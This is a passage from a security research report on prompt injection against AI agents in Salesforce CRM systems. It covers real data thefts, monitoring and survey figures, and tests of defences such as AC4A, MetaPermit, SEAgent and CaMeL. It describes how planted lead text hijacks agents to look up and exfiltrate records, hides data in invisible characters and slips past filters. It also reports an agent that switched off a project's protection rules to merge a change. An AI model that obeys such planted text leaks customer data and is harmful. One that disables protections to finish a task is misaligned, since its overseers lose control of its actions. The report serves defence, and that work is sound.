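The experiments mostly record whether an attack or a task succeeded, so an agent that leaks one email address scores the same as one that leaks 100,000. This hides how sharing settings affect the size of a leak. CRMArena-Pro runs on real Salesforce systems but doesn't compare private and open default sharing settings. CRM-Agent-Bench uses synthetic records without a CRM platform, so it doesn't test Salesforce's role hierarchy or sharing rules.

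The data is also small. The larger CRMArena-Pro system has 54,569 records of 25 types, while the invented company above has 200,000 contacts alone. More records give an attacker more to steal, but they can also make the agent's task harder. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger system may have been harder for models that can't handle long inputs. An attacker's instruction to collect every lead could fail for the same reason, or return only the first few hundred.

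Real employees may behave differently from simulated users. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a language model plays the customer and sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls. A salesperson who asked for a summary might notice a strange image or a draft addressed to someone she doesn't know, and report it. The company could then search its leads for similar text and remove the attacker's other attempts before anyone opened them. But the salesperson might also notice nothing, or a false message like the one in SalesBleed might reassure her.

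Platform filters should also lower the success rate. For instance, Salesforce's markers and its Trusted URLs check may stop an injection that succeeds against the model in a laboratory. It is hard to infer from tests of the model alone how much protection the filters add, because the same attacks may defeat both the model and the filters. An injection worded like a customer's ordinary question is hard for the model to recognise as an attack, and it contains few suspicious phrases for a filter to detect.

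## Thefts, monitoring data and surveys from organisations

Criminals have stolen customer data from the CRM systems of hundreds of companies since 2025. In the best-documented cases, they talked employees into approving malicious software or stole login tokens from a supplier whose product was connected to the CRM. Because these cases didn't involve prompt injection, they can't be used to estimate how often agents are hijacked. But they show how much an outsider can take once the platform accepts their queries as those of a trusted user, as it would if they hijacked an agent.

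### Phone calls from a fake IT department

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a criminal group that telephoned employees, often at English-speaking branches of multinational companies, and posed as IT support. The caller had the employee enter a code on the Salesforce page for connecting outside applications, which linked the company's system to the caller's copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce program that imports and exports records in bulk. Some callers had renamed the program "My Ticket Portal" to fit their story. The group later switched to its own scripts that did the same job.

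The application then inherited the employee's privileges and sent requests to Salesforce on her behalf, according to Microsoft (2026), which tracked the same kind of theft. An AI agent that connects through MCP gets its access in much the same way. An employee approves it, and Salesforce runs each request with her permissions. Google found that every theft it observed relied on manipulating people rather than on a flaw in Salesforce.

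The amount stolen varied with the thief's speed and the company's reaction. One thief downloaded records in small batches and had about 10% of the data when the company noticed and cut off his access. Another began with small test queries, then rapidly raised the volume until he had extracted entire tables. In the earlier formula for the loss, v × t limited the first theft, while only R, the records the employee could read, limited the second.

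If "entire tables" means every record the company had, the employee must have had very wide access, through open default sharing or a permission such as View All Records. Google doesn't describe the victims' sharing settings, so it's unclear from its account how many had left their records open.

In June 2025, the thieves also got into one of Google's own Salesforce systems, which held contact details and notes for small and medium businesses. Google says they had access for "a small window of time" and took basic business information, much of it already public. The loss was small partly because Google reacted quickly and partly because the system held little valuable data.

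Google does not say how long companies typically took to discover a theft. In some cases, the extortion began several months after the theft, with calls or emails demanding payment in bitcoin within 72 hours. A company that had not noticed the download might have first learned of it from the extortionist.

### Tokens stolen from a chatbot's supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connects to Salesforce with access tokens. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to log in to the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers and query the CRM directly, without needing to trick the chatbot. A count of attacks on AI agents that included Drift would therefore be a poor measure of prompt injection.

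*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the attackers' queries. The attackers first counted accounts, opportunities, users and cases. Salesforce runs an outside query with the rights of the login behind it, so these counts would have given them R, the number of records that the Drift connection could read.

They then requested twenty fields, including names, job titles and phone numbers, for the twenty active users who had logged in most recently. In another query, they requested up to 10,000 cases.

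Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Customers and support staff sometimes paste these into a support case while trying to fix a problem. The theft of one case containing a working key can therefore harm a company more than the theft of thousands of ordinary contacts, so the number of stolen records doesn't reliably measure the harm.

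The published report doesn't list the rights that customers had granted to Drift, but the queries show that the connection could read accounts, deals, staff details and support cases. A tool that lets website visitors contact a company has little need for the whole archive of cases. Larsen and colleagues tell customers to check the activity of the "Drift connection user", the user account under which the application ran. The loss depended on that user's rights, as it would for an agent with a dedicated agent user. Tighter limits on what ordinary salespeople could see would not have reduced it.

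The same attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google's email service, and used them on 9 August to read email from a very small number of accounts. Google says they could open only the accounts at each company that were specifically connected to Drift. A Drift Email token opened one mailbox, while the Salesforce tokens opened the customer records of whole companies, so the amount of data at risk depended on how much access each customer had given the token.

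Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop later wrote that the attacks "impacted more than 700 companies", omitting "potentially" and making the figure sound like a count of confirmed thefts.

The earliest known access was on 8 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens twelve days later, on 20 August. The attackers had deleted their query jobs to hide the theft, but this didn't affect the logs, so customers could still reconstruct it. Many would have learned about it from someone else. According to Panther, a company that sells software for detecting such intrusions, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, heard on 23 August, three days after the tokens were revoked, that an outsider had been in its Salesforce system.

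### Later thefts through suppliers

The same method worked again in November 2025, this time through applications made by Gainsight. According to Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce acknowledged "unusual activity" involving the applications on 20 November and revoked their access. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce systems that the attackers might have reached.

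In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, which supplies companies with information about their competitors. OffSeq's *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* describes how the attackers used Klue's service accounts to create tokens, then ran scripts that copied data from Klue customers' Salesforce systems over about 24 hours. At their busiest, the scripts made nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes.

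That is more than five times the pace of the agent in the invented company, which made 720 queries an hour. If each query had returned Salesforce's maximum of 2,000 rows, the scripts would have retrieved almost two million records in those 15 minutes. The real figure was probably lower, since few queries return the maximum. Salesforce's daily call limit would not have stopped the scripts either. If each query took one call, a full day at that pace would use about 96,000 calls, less than a fifth of the invented company's allowance of 500,000.

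Klue identified the unauthorised activity on 12 June, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft lists an address that the attackers used for CRM queries on 11 June. Klue discovered the activity within about a day, which is fast compared with the Drift theft, but the whole extraction also took only about a day. The customers who lost data included the security companies Huntress and Tanium. Their expertise helped them little because the attackers came in through access that each customer had given to a supplier.

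Microsoft says such thefts were hard to spot because the requests came from approved applications with valid tokens. The attackers read accounts, contacts and cases in bulk without causing any unusual sign-in, and the activity often looked the same as the application's normal work. A hijacked agent would be at least as hard to notice, since it also uses a valid login and its job is to look up customer records.

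Attackers have also begun to use their own AI. Hunt (2026), in the short news report *Salesforce Flags ARTEX Abuse in Environments*, relays Salesforce's warning about ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents for testing network security. Several groups used it against Salesforce customers, along with stolen credentials and the sessions of trusted applications. Salesforce's logs showed the attackers writing new automation as they went, faster than a human operator could.

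Hunt's account is second-hand, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the tool similarly. It reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX can also work out what a stolen Microsoft cloud credential permits, and each check takes less than a second. The Drift attackers had to write their own count queries to learn how far their access went, and ARTEX automates that kind of reconnaissance.

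In the Salesforce attacks, the intruders deployed their own Apex code immediately after getting in. Deploying code requires a developer's or an administrator's rights, so some of the stolen logins must have had those rights. Apex can also run in system mode, which would let the intruders read records that the login itself could not open. The attacks support the argument that access rules built around human speed are no longer suitable, but they provide no evidence about prompt injection because the intruders did not hijack a company's own agent.

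### Records left open to visitors

The thefts described so far began with someone else's login. In another series of attacks, loose settings alone let thieves take data without a login.

Companies use Salesforce's Experience Cloud to build portals for customers and partners. Visitors who haven't signed in share a single guest user with its own permissions. Salesforce fixes guests' default access to records at Private, but an administrator can still write sharing rules that open records to them, for example to let visitors search a list of branches. If a rule is too broad, anyone on the internet can read the records it covers.

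In January 2026, Google's security company Mandiant released AuraInspector, a free tool that helps companies find such mistakes. By March, an attacker had modified it to extract data as well as find it, and was scanning public Salesforce sites in bulk. Salesforce told The Hacker News (2026) that the attacker was "exploiting overly permissive guest user settings".

The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) reports research by Reco, a company that sells security for AI agents, on a different attacker who had been active for longer. Reco found that a single server, hosted through a German provider, had sent automated requests to the portals for more than a year. The targets included banks, telecoms companies, public bodies and firms that sell security software. One target logged over 560,000 events from the server, which was still active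 in August 2026.

An event is a logged request, so the figure doesn't measure how many records were stolen. The article also promotes Reco's other material and names no victims, which makes its account difficult to check. But Salesforce had already blamed loose guest settings for the attacks in March, and Reco gives the same explanation. If the guest user has permission to read a record, an attacker can request it directly, even when the site shows it only to people who sign in.

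Of all the attacks, these come closest to showing that loose sharing increases the loss. The attacker worked at the same speed and with the same tools at every target, and the data he got depended on what each company had opened to guests. But a company can lock down its guest user and still leave every contact open to every employee.

| Theft | Way in | Whose rights | Reported scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
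| Phone calls, 2025 | Program approved by an employee | The employee's | From about 10% of the data to entire tables | One theft stopped partway; extortion sometimes months later |
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen tokens | The Drift connection's | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Twelve days from first known access to revocation |
| Gainsight, November 2025 | Stolen tokens | The application's | More than 200 systems potentially affected | Salesforce acknowledged it on 20 November |
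| Klue, June 2026 | Supplier's service accounts | The Klue connection's | Nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes | Extraction took about a day, as did discovery |
| Guest portals, since 2025 | No login | The guest user's | Over 560,000 logged events at one target | More than a year, and still active |

### Findings from monitored agents

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures for September and October 2026 from Pluto Security, which sells software that monitors companies' AI agents. Pluto rated 74,037 findings in AI conversations as medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent puts data or systems at risk with tools it is allowed to use. Less than 1% were cases in which prompt injection hijacked the agent's goal.

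Zorz gives an example of the larger category. A developer asked an agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent, which nobody had attacked, switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them back on.

Programming is overrepresented in these figures. In September, Pluto's automatic ratings put 10.2% of coding sessions at medium risk or higher. The share was similar when people used AI to build agents or automations (10.6%), but only 3.2% when they produced other things, such as documents and messages.

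A CRM agent usually produces summaries and customer emails, which belong with the documents and messages. That suggests it would set off fewer alarms overall. But injection could easily make up a larger share of those alarms, because an agent that handles leads reads text from strangers all day. A programming agent also reads web pages and other people's software, but it works mostly on the company's own code.

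A detector can also miss injections or put them in the wrong category. In ForcedLeak, the planted text looked like a customer's questions, and the agent was allowed to look up the leads. A detector that didn't recognise the questions as an attack might record nothing, or it might flag the unusual lookup as tool misuse, since the agent used its legitimate tools in a way that put data at risk. Zorz doesn't report how Pluto classifies an event that fits both prompt injection and tool misuse.

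Suppose that injections are exactly 1% of Pluto's findings, and that its software catches 90% of other problems but only 20% of injections. Injections would then make up about 4% of all problems. For that share to reach nearly a third, the software would have to miss 98% of injections. Poor detection alone is therefore unlikely to hide widespread injections among the agents Pluto monitors. This estimate is weak evidence about agents that run inside a CRM platform, which Pluto may not monitor.

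False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count. Pluto describes its critical alerts as pattern matches that it has not confirmed as attacks. Even careful investigators can mistake security tests for attacks. Microsoft removed addresses from its published list of those used in the Salesforce thefts after discovering that two belonged to a researcher. Because there are so few findings of injection, a handful of security tests could make up a noticeable part of the total.

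The low share of injections may also reflect a lack of attempts rather than strong resistance by agents. An injection is counted only if an attacker plants the text, an agent reads and obeys it, and the software detects it. Tool misuse needs no attacker, so it can happen in any session. In the laboratory tests, planted instructions succeeded against the strongest models in 0% to 10% of attempts on most tasks. Pluto's figure is compatible with any of those rates if few people are attempting injections.

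The percentages also give every finding the same weight. Under 1% of 74,037 findings could still mean several hundred injections in two months. One successful injection could expose 144,000 contacts in an hour at the invented company with public read access, while many cases of tool misuse lead to nothing worse than a reprimand for whoever set up the agent.

Pluto's data on human approval, which Salesforce relied on in its answer to the PipeLeak attack, is more worrying. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, but users can switch these requests off. In 94% of the organisations with heavy agent use (at least 1,000 sessions a month), at least one session ran without them. Yotam Perkal, who directs Pluto's security research, stresses that this is a share of organisations, not users. A single employee could therefore put a company among the 94% by switching the requests off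 for one session.

### Injection by criminals

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection aimed at AI agents. This is evidence of interest and effort, but not that anyone has used such a tool to steal the contents of a CRM. 三村 found no public sign that criminals had exploited SalesBleed. However, PromptArmor based its benchmark on attacks it had found in real use, so some injections are in use outside the laboratory.

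Few thieves need prompt injection while easier methods work. A phone call to one employee could yield entire tables, and tokens stolen from a supplier gave access to hundreds of companies at once. A lead planted with malicious instructions works only if an employee asks an agent about it, the model follows the instructions, and there is a way to send data out of the platform. Even then, the thief may get only what the agent can fit into an email.

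That could change quickly. Companies are responding to the 2025 thefts by restricting which applications can connect and by watching for bulk downloads. If these measures succeed, attackers will still be able to submit injections through public web forms, because sales departments can't do without them. A tool that writes and tests injections automatically would also remove much of the work of preparing these attacks.

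Some injections may already have succeeded without being noticed. Logs can record a hijacked agent's lookups as the employee's own, and the thief may take only a few hundred records. In the phone-based thefts, the extortion sometimes came months later, and extortionists have no reason to explain how they got in. The lack of confirmed cases is fair evidence against a large wave of CRM thefts by injection so far, but much weaker evidence against a few undetected ones.

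### What companies say about their own controls

Syskit, which sells software for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people in charge of that system at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Microsoft 365, which includes email, documents and file sharing through SharePoint, isn't a CRM, but its AI assistant Copilot also works with the user's existing permissions.

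Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on this data. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing beforehand, while the rest had done a partial review or none. The article gives the 43% both as a share of all respondents (about 141 people) and as a share of organisations with agents deployed (about 107).

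In the same survey, 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, much like the use of a builder's credentials in Copilot Studio. This wouldn't include pass-through inheritance, where the agent has the rights of each user instead. Since pass-through is the standard design for Salesforce's employee agents, inherited permissions are probably far more common than 9%.

The 9% is also only about 29 people, if all 327 respondents answered the question. Even if they were a random sample, which is doubtful, the true figure could be three percentage points higher or lower. Some respondents may not have known the answer. Duffy, who gave his Copilot Studio agent his own ServiceNow login, might well have answered that the agent had only read access.

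Syskit has an interest in these results. Its chief executive, Toni Frankola, said that few organisations check what their AI can reach and that "fewer still plan to spend anything on finding out". The survey's most alarming figure is that 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident in the past two years. However, the question was about incidents or data exposure "attributable to M365 misconfigurations or over-permissioned access", not about AI. The share with a confirmed incident was 39%.

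*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work, so many of the 70% must have had smaller actions in mind.

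Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, comments on the results, and Illumio may well have sponsored the survey. The company sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another, so it would benefit from one of the findings. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Nandakumara's explanation is still persuasive. He argues that a company finds it hard to say in advance what a new agent will need, so it plans to tighten the permissions later, and "that day rarely comes". Salesforce administrators grant Modify All to people for much the same reason.

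In both surveys, respondents were confident when the question was general and much less so when it asked for something specific:

| Survey | General claim | More specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Syskit | 91% are confident they can see which agents are active and what those can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Syskit | 83% know exactly who can access sensitive data | 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour |
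| October 2026 | 84% can see how AI systems access data | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |

These pairs don't all contradict each other. A company can know what its agents reach without having written a policy, and an hour is a tight deadline for an access report. But 55% of Syskit's respondents would need a day or longer to produce one. The scripts in the Klue theft finished in about a day, so many companies would still be working out who could read what after the theft was over.

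The gap between 84% and 49% is harder to excuse. A company that can't trace each action can't tell whether the salesperson or a planted instruction was behind four hundred lookups. The 49% may also be too high, since respondents were assessing their own systems and had rated them generously on the general question.

### How openly companies share CRM records

None of these sources shows how many companies leave their CRM records open to all employees, or how many users have rights such as View All Records. Syskit's survey comes closest, but it covers Microsoft 365. It found that 41% of organisations leave SharePoint sites accessible to all staff without restrictions, and 33% have files shared with "Everyone".

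These figures suggest that loose sharing is common, but they don't measure sharing in CRM platforms. The 41% would include an organisation that had opened everything, but might also include one whose only open site is about the staff canteen. SharePoint files also become open one site or one link at a time, whereas a single default in Salesforce opens every contact at once. A careless choice there has far larger consequences, though an administrator has only one place to check.

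The attacks on guest portals show that some companies give even anonymous visitors too much access. Reco and Salesforce looked only at portals where an attack had succeeded, so their figures can't show how common the mistake is. They neither support nor contradict AutoRABIT's claim that most companies start with generous sharing.

A count of companies with public defaults would still be a poor measure of exposure. Suppose a company sets contacts to Private and then writes a rule that shares all of them with all employees. It would be counted as private, even though every employee could read every contact. The share of records that an ordinary user can read is a more useful measure. If a salesperson can read 500 of a company's 200,000 contacts under private sharing, that share is 0.25%, and it would rise to 100% under public read access.

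Salesforce holds its customers' settings and could publish the share of contacts that a typical salesperson can see, across all customers, without naming any of them. A company can find its own share in a few minutes. An administrator logs in to a test account with a typical salesperson's role and permissions, runs the same count of contacts that the Drift attackers ran before they took anything, and compares the result with the total.

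### Why surveys find so much more trouble than monitoring

In the October survey, three in four organisations reported at least one security issue or warning sign involving AI in the past year. Prompt injection appeared in under 1% of Pluto's risky findings. These results measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The survey's category is much broader. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three problems: an agent connecting to a system without approval, an agent accessing data it shouldn't have seen, and an agent starting an action nobody had approved. An attacker could cause any of these, but so could an agent taking a shortcut or an administrator who had granted too much access. Pluto would probably classify most of them as tool misuse, its largest category. Both sources indicate that agents often overstep, usually without having been attacked.

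Surveys also use a different unit. They count an organisation as affected if something went wrong once in a year, however many sessions went well. If one agent session in 10,000 goes wrong and sessions are independent, a company that runs 12,000 sessions a year has about a 70% chance of at least one problem. A failure rate of 0.01% per session can therefore produce a survey headline close to "three in four".

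The same arithmetic applies to injection. If one session in 100,000 involved a successful injection, a monitoring company would hardly notice it among thousands of other findings. But a company with 12,000 sessions a year would have about an 11% chance of at least one successful injection that year, and a company with 100,000 sessions would have about a 63% chance. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for CRM agents.

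## Tests of agents with narrower rights and other defences

A company can reduce the loss from a hijacked agent by lowering any term in the earlier formula: the number of records the agent can reach (R), its reading rate (v), the time until someone stops it (t) or the capacity of the exit channel (c). It can also lower the chance that planted text takes effect (p).

| What the defence lowers | Defences |
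|---|---|
| Reachable records (R) | Private sharing, rights limited to one task |
| Reading rate (v) | Query limits, permission budgets |
| Time until stopped (t) | Expiring permissions, alerts |
| Exit capacity (c) | Link filters, human confirmation, rules on where data may go |
| Chance of success (p) | Checks of each action against the request, planning before reading untrusted text |

Researchers tested most of these on simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. None of the tests below ran on a CRM platform.

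### Rights for a single task

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to cap an agent's permissions at the user's and then reduce them as far as possible. Pass-through inheritance follows only the first part of this advice.

Suppose a salesperson asks her agent to summarise the lead on her screen. The software could create a temporary permission to read only that lead, check every request against both this permission and her own rights, and cancel the permission once the summary is done. A planted instruction to look up other leads would fail, even though she is allowed to read them herself. The software sets the scope from her choice of record, which the attacker can't change. If a language model chose the scope after reading the lead, the planted text could lead it to choose a wider one.

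*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that makes such checks. The application's developer arranges its data in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. Each permission allows one action on one branch of the tree, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a request, a function written by the developer works out which permissions the request needs. AC4A allows the request only if the permissions the user has granted cover everything it needs. It checks each action separately, so permission to read data never allows the agent to change it.

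In a CRM, an agent with permission to read one lead might request all leads. AC4A would subtract the permitted lead from the request and refuse because other leads remain.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. They deliberately triggered requests that AC4A should block. They did not measure attack success, task success or running cost, so the demonstrations show only that the checks work as designed.

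In AC4A, planted text can't change a permission that the user created by hand. But AC4A has a mode in which a language model proposes missing permissions for the user to approve, and another, named "YOLO", that grants them automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model in both modes, and describe YOLO as "not secure at all" apart from its log.

They consider upkeep the main practical problem, because a mistake in the developer's functions can block legitimate work or let the agent read too much. A CRM vendor knows what its standard actions read, but each customer would have to describe what its custom actions read. Permissions also last until someone removes them. A salesperson who approves access to one lead each working day would leave her agent with access to about 250 leads after a year.

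### Permissions that expire and run out

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose lending permissions to agents for a limited time. The agent starts with a few basic rights and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowed rights drain a budget that slowly refills, and the agent loses them all if the budget reaches zero. The cost per minute is:

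*cost* = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s depends on how many of three conditions the session has met: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The value of s is 1.5 with one condition and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. A condition counts even after a permission expires, because the agent's working text may still contain the data.

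Parkinson and colleagues simulated a programming agent with a budget of 600 units that refilled at five units a minute. Planted text made the agent request access to one private code repository a minute. It obtained eight, but the ninth needed more units than it had left. Its temporary access to all eight ended when the budget ran out, about 18 minutes after the first request. The budget only limited how much code the agent held, while the ban on combining all three conditions stopped it from publishing that code.

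The agent's owner and the organisation's security team write the limits, and separate software enforces them, so planted text can't alter them. Planted text can still make the agent waste its budget, which would block legitimate work. The simulation's settings were chosen to illustrate the idea, and the paper warns against treating the simulation as an empirical result. It provides no rates of attack success or task success.

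The budget measures how long an agent holds permissions, not how many records it reads, so the size of each permission matters far more than the size of the budget. With the simulation's settings, one permission to read a whole contacts table would use three units a minute, less than the refill. An agent at the invented company could keep it for the full 60-minute loan and read 144,000 contacts. If each permission covered a single contact and the agent returned it after a second, the agent could read only about 70 contacts before the next permission required more units than it had left.

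### Checking each action against the request

In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers five fixed questions before each tool call: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the details of the call match the request. The system then applies the first rule that fits the answers, from a short list its designer wrote in advance, and refuses the call if no rule fits.

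In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob, but a note planted in her transactions instructs it to pay Eve. Using the payment tool fits Alice's request, but the recipient doesn't, so a rule blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob. In a CRM, the same check would block a search for every lead if the salesperson had asked for a summary of one.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks, using 7,545 attack cases for each model. The attack success rate fell from 26.5% to zero on Qwen3-235B and from 2.9% to 0.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers found that none of the six remaining cases on MiniMax-M2.7 involved a malicious action.

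Ma and colleagues also gave the checking model 95 malicious calls directly, along with planted text that revealed the rules and told it which answers to give. MetaPermit refused all 95, although the text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of them. They write that planted text can't affect the first two answers because these depend only on the user's request. But a single model produces all five answers from a prompt that includes earlier tool results, and the first answer changed in two calls and the second in one, which could be chance. Using a separate model that sees only the request for those two answers would rule out any effect from the planted text.

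MetaPermit's decisions are not very consistent. When the researchers repeated 50 decisions 20 times each, only 42% came out the same every time, compared with 32% for a model that simply answered yes or no. A salesperson's agent might therefore complete a lookup in the morning and fail at the same lookup in the afternoon.

The method also depends on the user making a specific request. In ForcedLeak, the employee told the agent to answer the questions in the lead, which included a request for other leads' email addresses. The checking model could reasonably classify the lookup as matching the employee's request.

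### Rules on where data may go

Mandatory access control applies a central policy regardless of the rights individual users and programs hold. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built SEAgent, a version for agents. It labels each tool by properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its data comes from an unverified source. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between tools. Before each call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths, such as one from unverified outside data to a tool that makes an important change, or from sensitive personal data to the email tool. It checks the most specific rules first and allows the call if no rule matches.

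On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured task success on different tests, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how many legitimate tasks SEAgent's rules blocked. On 214 everyday tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues suggest labelling as trusted.

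A CRM can't do the same with web leads, which come from strangers. Applied literally, SEAgent's rules would stop an agent that has read a lead from updating it or replying to it. A company could add an exception for certain email addresses, but SEAgent matches addresses against fixed patterns, and the right recipient differs for every lead.

Ji and colleagues say developers should ideally write the labels, but in their tests OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Planted text can't change labels or rules during a task. But when a rule asks the user to decide, she can choose to always allow a pattern, so one careless answer can permanently weaken the policy.

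Information-flow control attaches the restrictions to the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The second reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.

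Suppose a salesperson asks the agent to email a customer, Dana, the status of her order. The program finds the order, extracts the status and sends it to Dana. Text planted in the order can't add a search for other customers, because the program was complete before either model read the order. If another customer's details entered the email, the tags on those details would show that Dana may not read them, and a rule could block the message.

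Ma and colleagues cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with almost no successful attacks. CaMeL did much worse in their own tests and completed none of the attacked tasks in AgentDyn. The programs that MiniMax-M2.7 wrote for CaMeL often fetched some data and then stopped. A stronger model might write better programs, but some tasks are hard to plan before reading any data.

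*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this problem in tasks where untrusted text specifies the steps, such as when a support agent has to carry out the request in a customer's email. It also notes that separate planning protects the sequence of actions but not the values passed between them. Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness in CaMeL. In their attack, a homeowner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a message, and text added to the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. A rule against using IDs from messages would have blocked the attack, but also the homeowner's request.

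*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related design, gives a sound guarantee for agents that write arbitrary programs.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of adding strict labels to an agent that already plans in advance. Under these labels, a value derived from several sources was as confidential as the most confidential source and only as trusted as the least trusted one. The labels reduced the number of successful attacks from four of 949 to none. But they also stopped about 53% of all runs, typically because the plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data. Much legitimate work uses outside data this way, including replying to a lead.

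*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the agent ways to continue after a refusal. The agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted text, and the copy may return only restricted values, such as numbers or choices from a fixed list. For a lead, these might be the product, the number of employees and the urgency. An attacker can falsify all three but cannot fit an instruction into them. A person or a preset rule can also approve one exact call without giving the agent any lasting right.

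In 20 simulated office workflows, none of 600 attacks succeeded with APPA on, while 30.0% to 39.5% succeeded with it off. Most of APPA's usefulness came from the features that let tasks continue. With one model, removing the temporary copies cut task success from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the suggested remedies cut it to 35.0%.

The corresponding author works for a vendor, Archestra, and the policies closely fitted the workflows. The 600 attempts reused 20 designs, so they are weaker evidence than 600 different attacks would be. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because leading models already resist its standard attacks. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the same model was vulnerable without it, as Qwen3-235B was.

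### Confirmation, link filters, query limits and alerts

Human confirmation limits the exit channel to what people approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their programming agent's permission requests. This rate doesn't show that users approved attacks, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were malicious. But someone who approves requests that often can easily stop reading them.

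Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can hide data in an email using characters that don't appear on screen, so even a careful reader can miss the theft. In a CRM, the recipient would look right too, because a reply to a planted lead goes to the address the attacker entered. Software can strip invisible characters before the email is sent. CaMeL's tags could also block the email, since other customers' details aren't allowed to go to that address.

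None of these studies measures how often link filters fail. The published attacks are the best available evidence, and SalesBleed got past Salesforce's filter. Even a perfect link filter would not stop data leaking through email or comments on support cases.

Query limits also lack evidence, apart from the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues. If a limit of 200 contacts an hour applied across all of a user's queries, a hijacked agent would need 1,000 hours to read all 200,000. It could still take 8,000 in a 40-hour week if nobody noticed, and an attacker who hijacked ten agents could take ten times as many.

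Alerts help people stop the agent sooner, but detection can come too late, as it did for Klue's customers. The invented company would still lose 24,000 contacts if an analyst responded within ten minutes. An automatic stop after 1,000 contacts would prevent most of that loss, but it would also interrupt legitimate bulk work.

False alarms make quick responses harder because analysts could easily miss a real hijacking among them. If the 400 salespeople each use the agent five times a day and 1% of sessions trigger an alert, analysts receive 20 alerts a day, or about 5,000 in a working year.

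### The cost in useful work

The main objection to narrow rights is that they make agents less useful. Companies buy agents partly to handle requests that nobody anticipated, and permissions written in advance can't cover those. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation and deliberately propose designs that stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

| Defence and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Added cost |
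|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B | 62.4% | 50.1% | An extra model check per tool call; no figure |
| MetaPermit, MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.8% | 53.9% | As above |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-235B | 62.4% | 42.2% | 2.8× token overhead in an earlier test |
| CaMeL, MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.8% | 25.8% | As above |
| Strict labels in SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | No figure |
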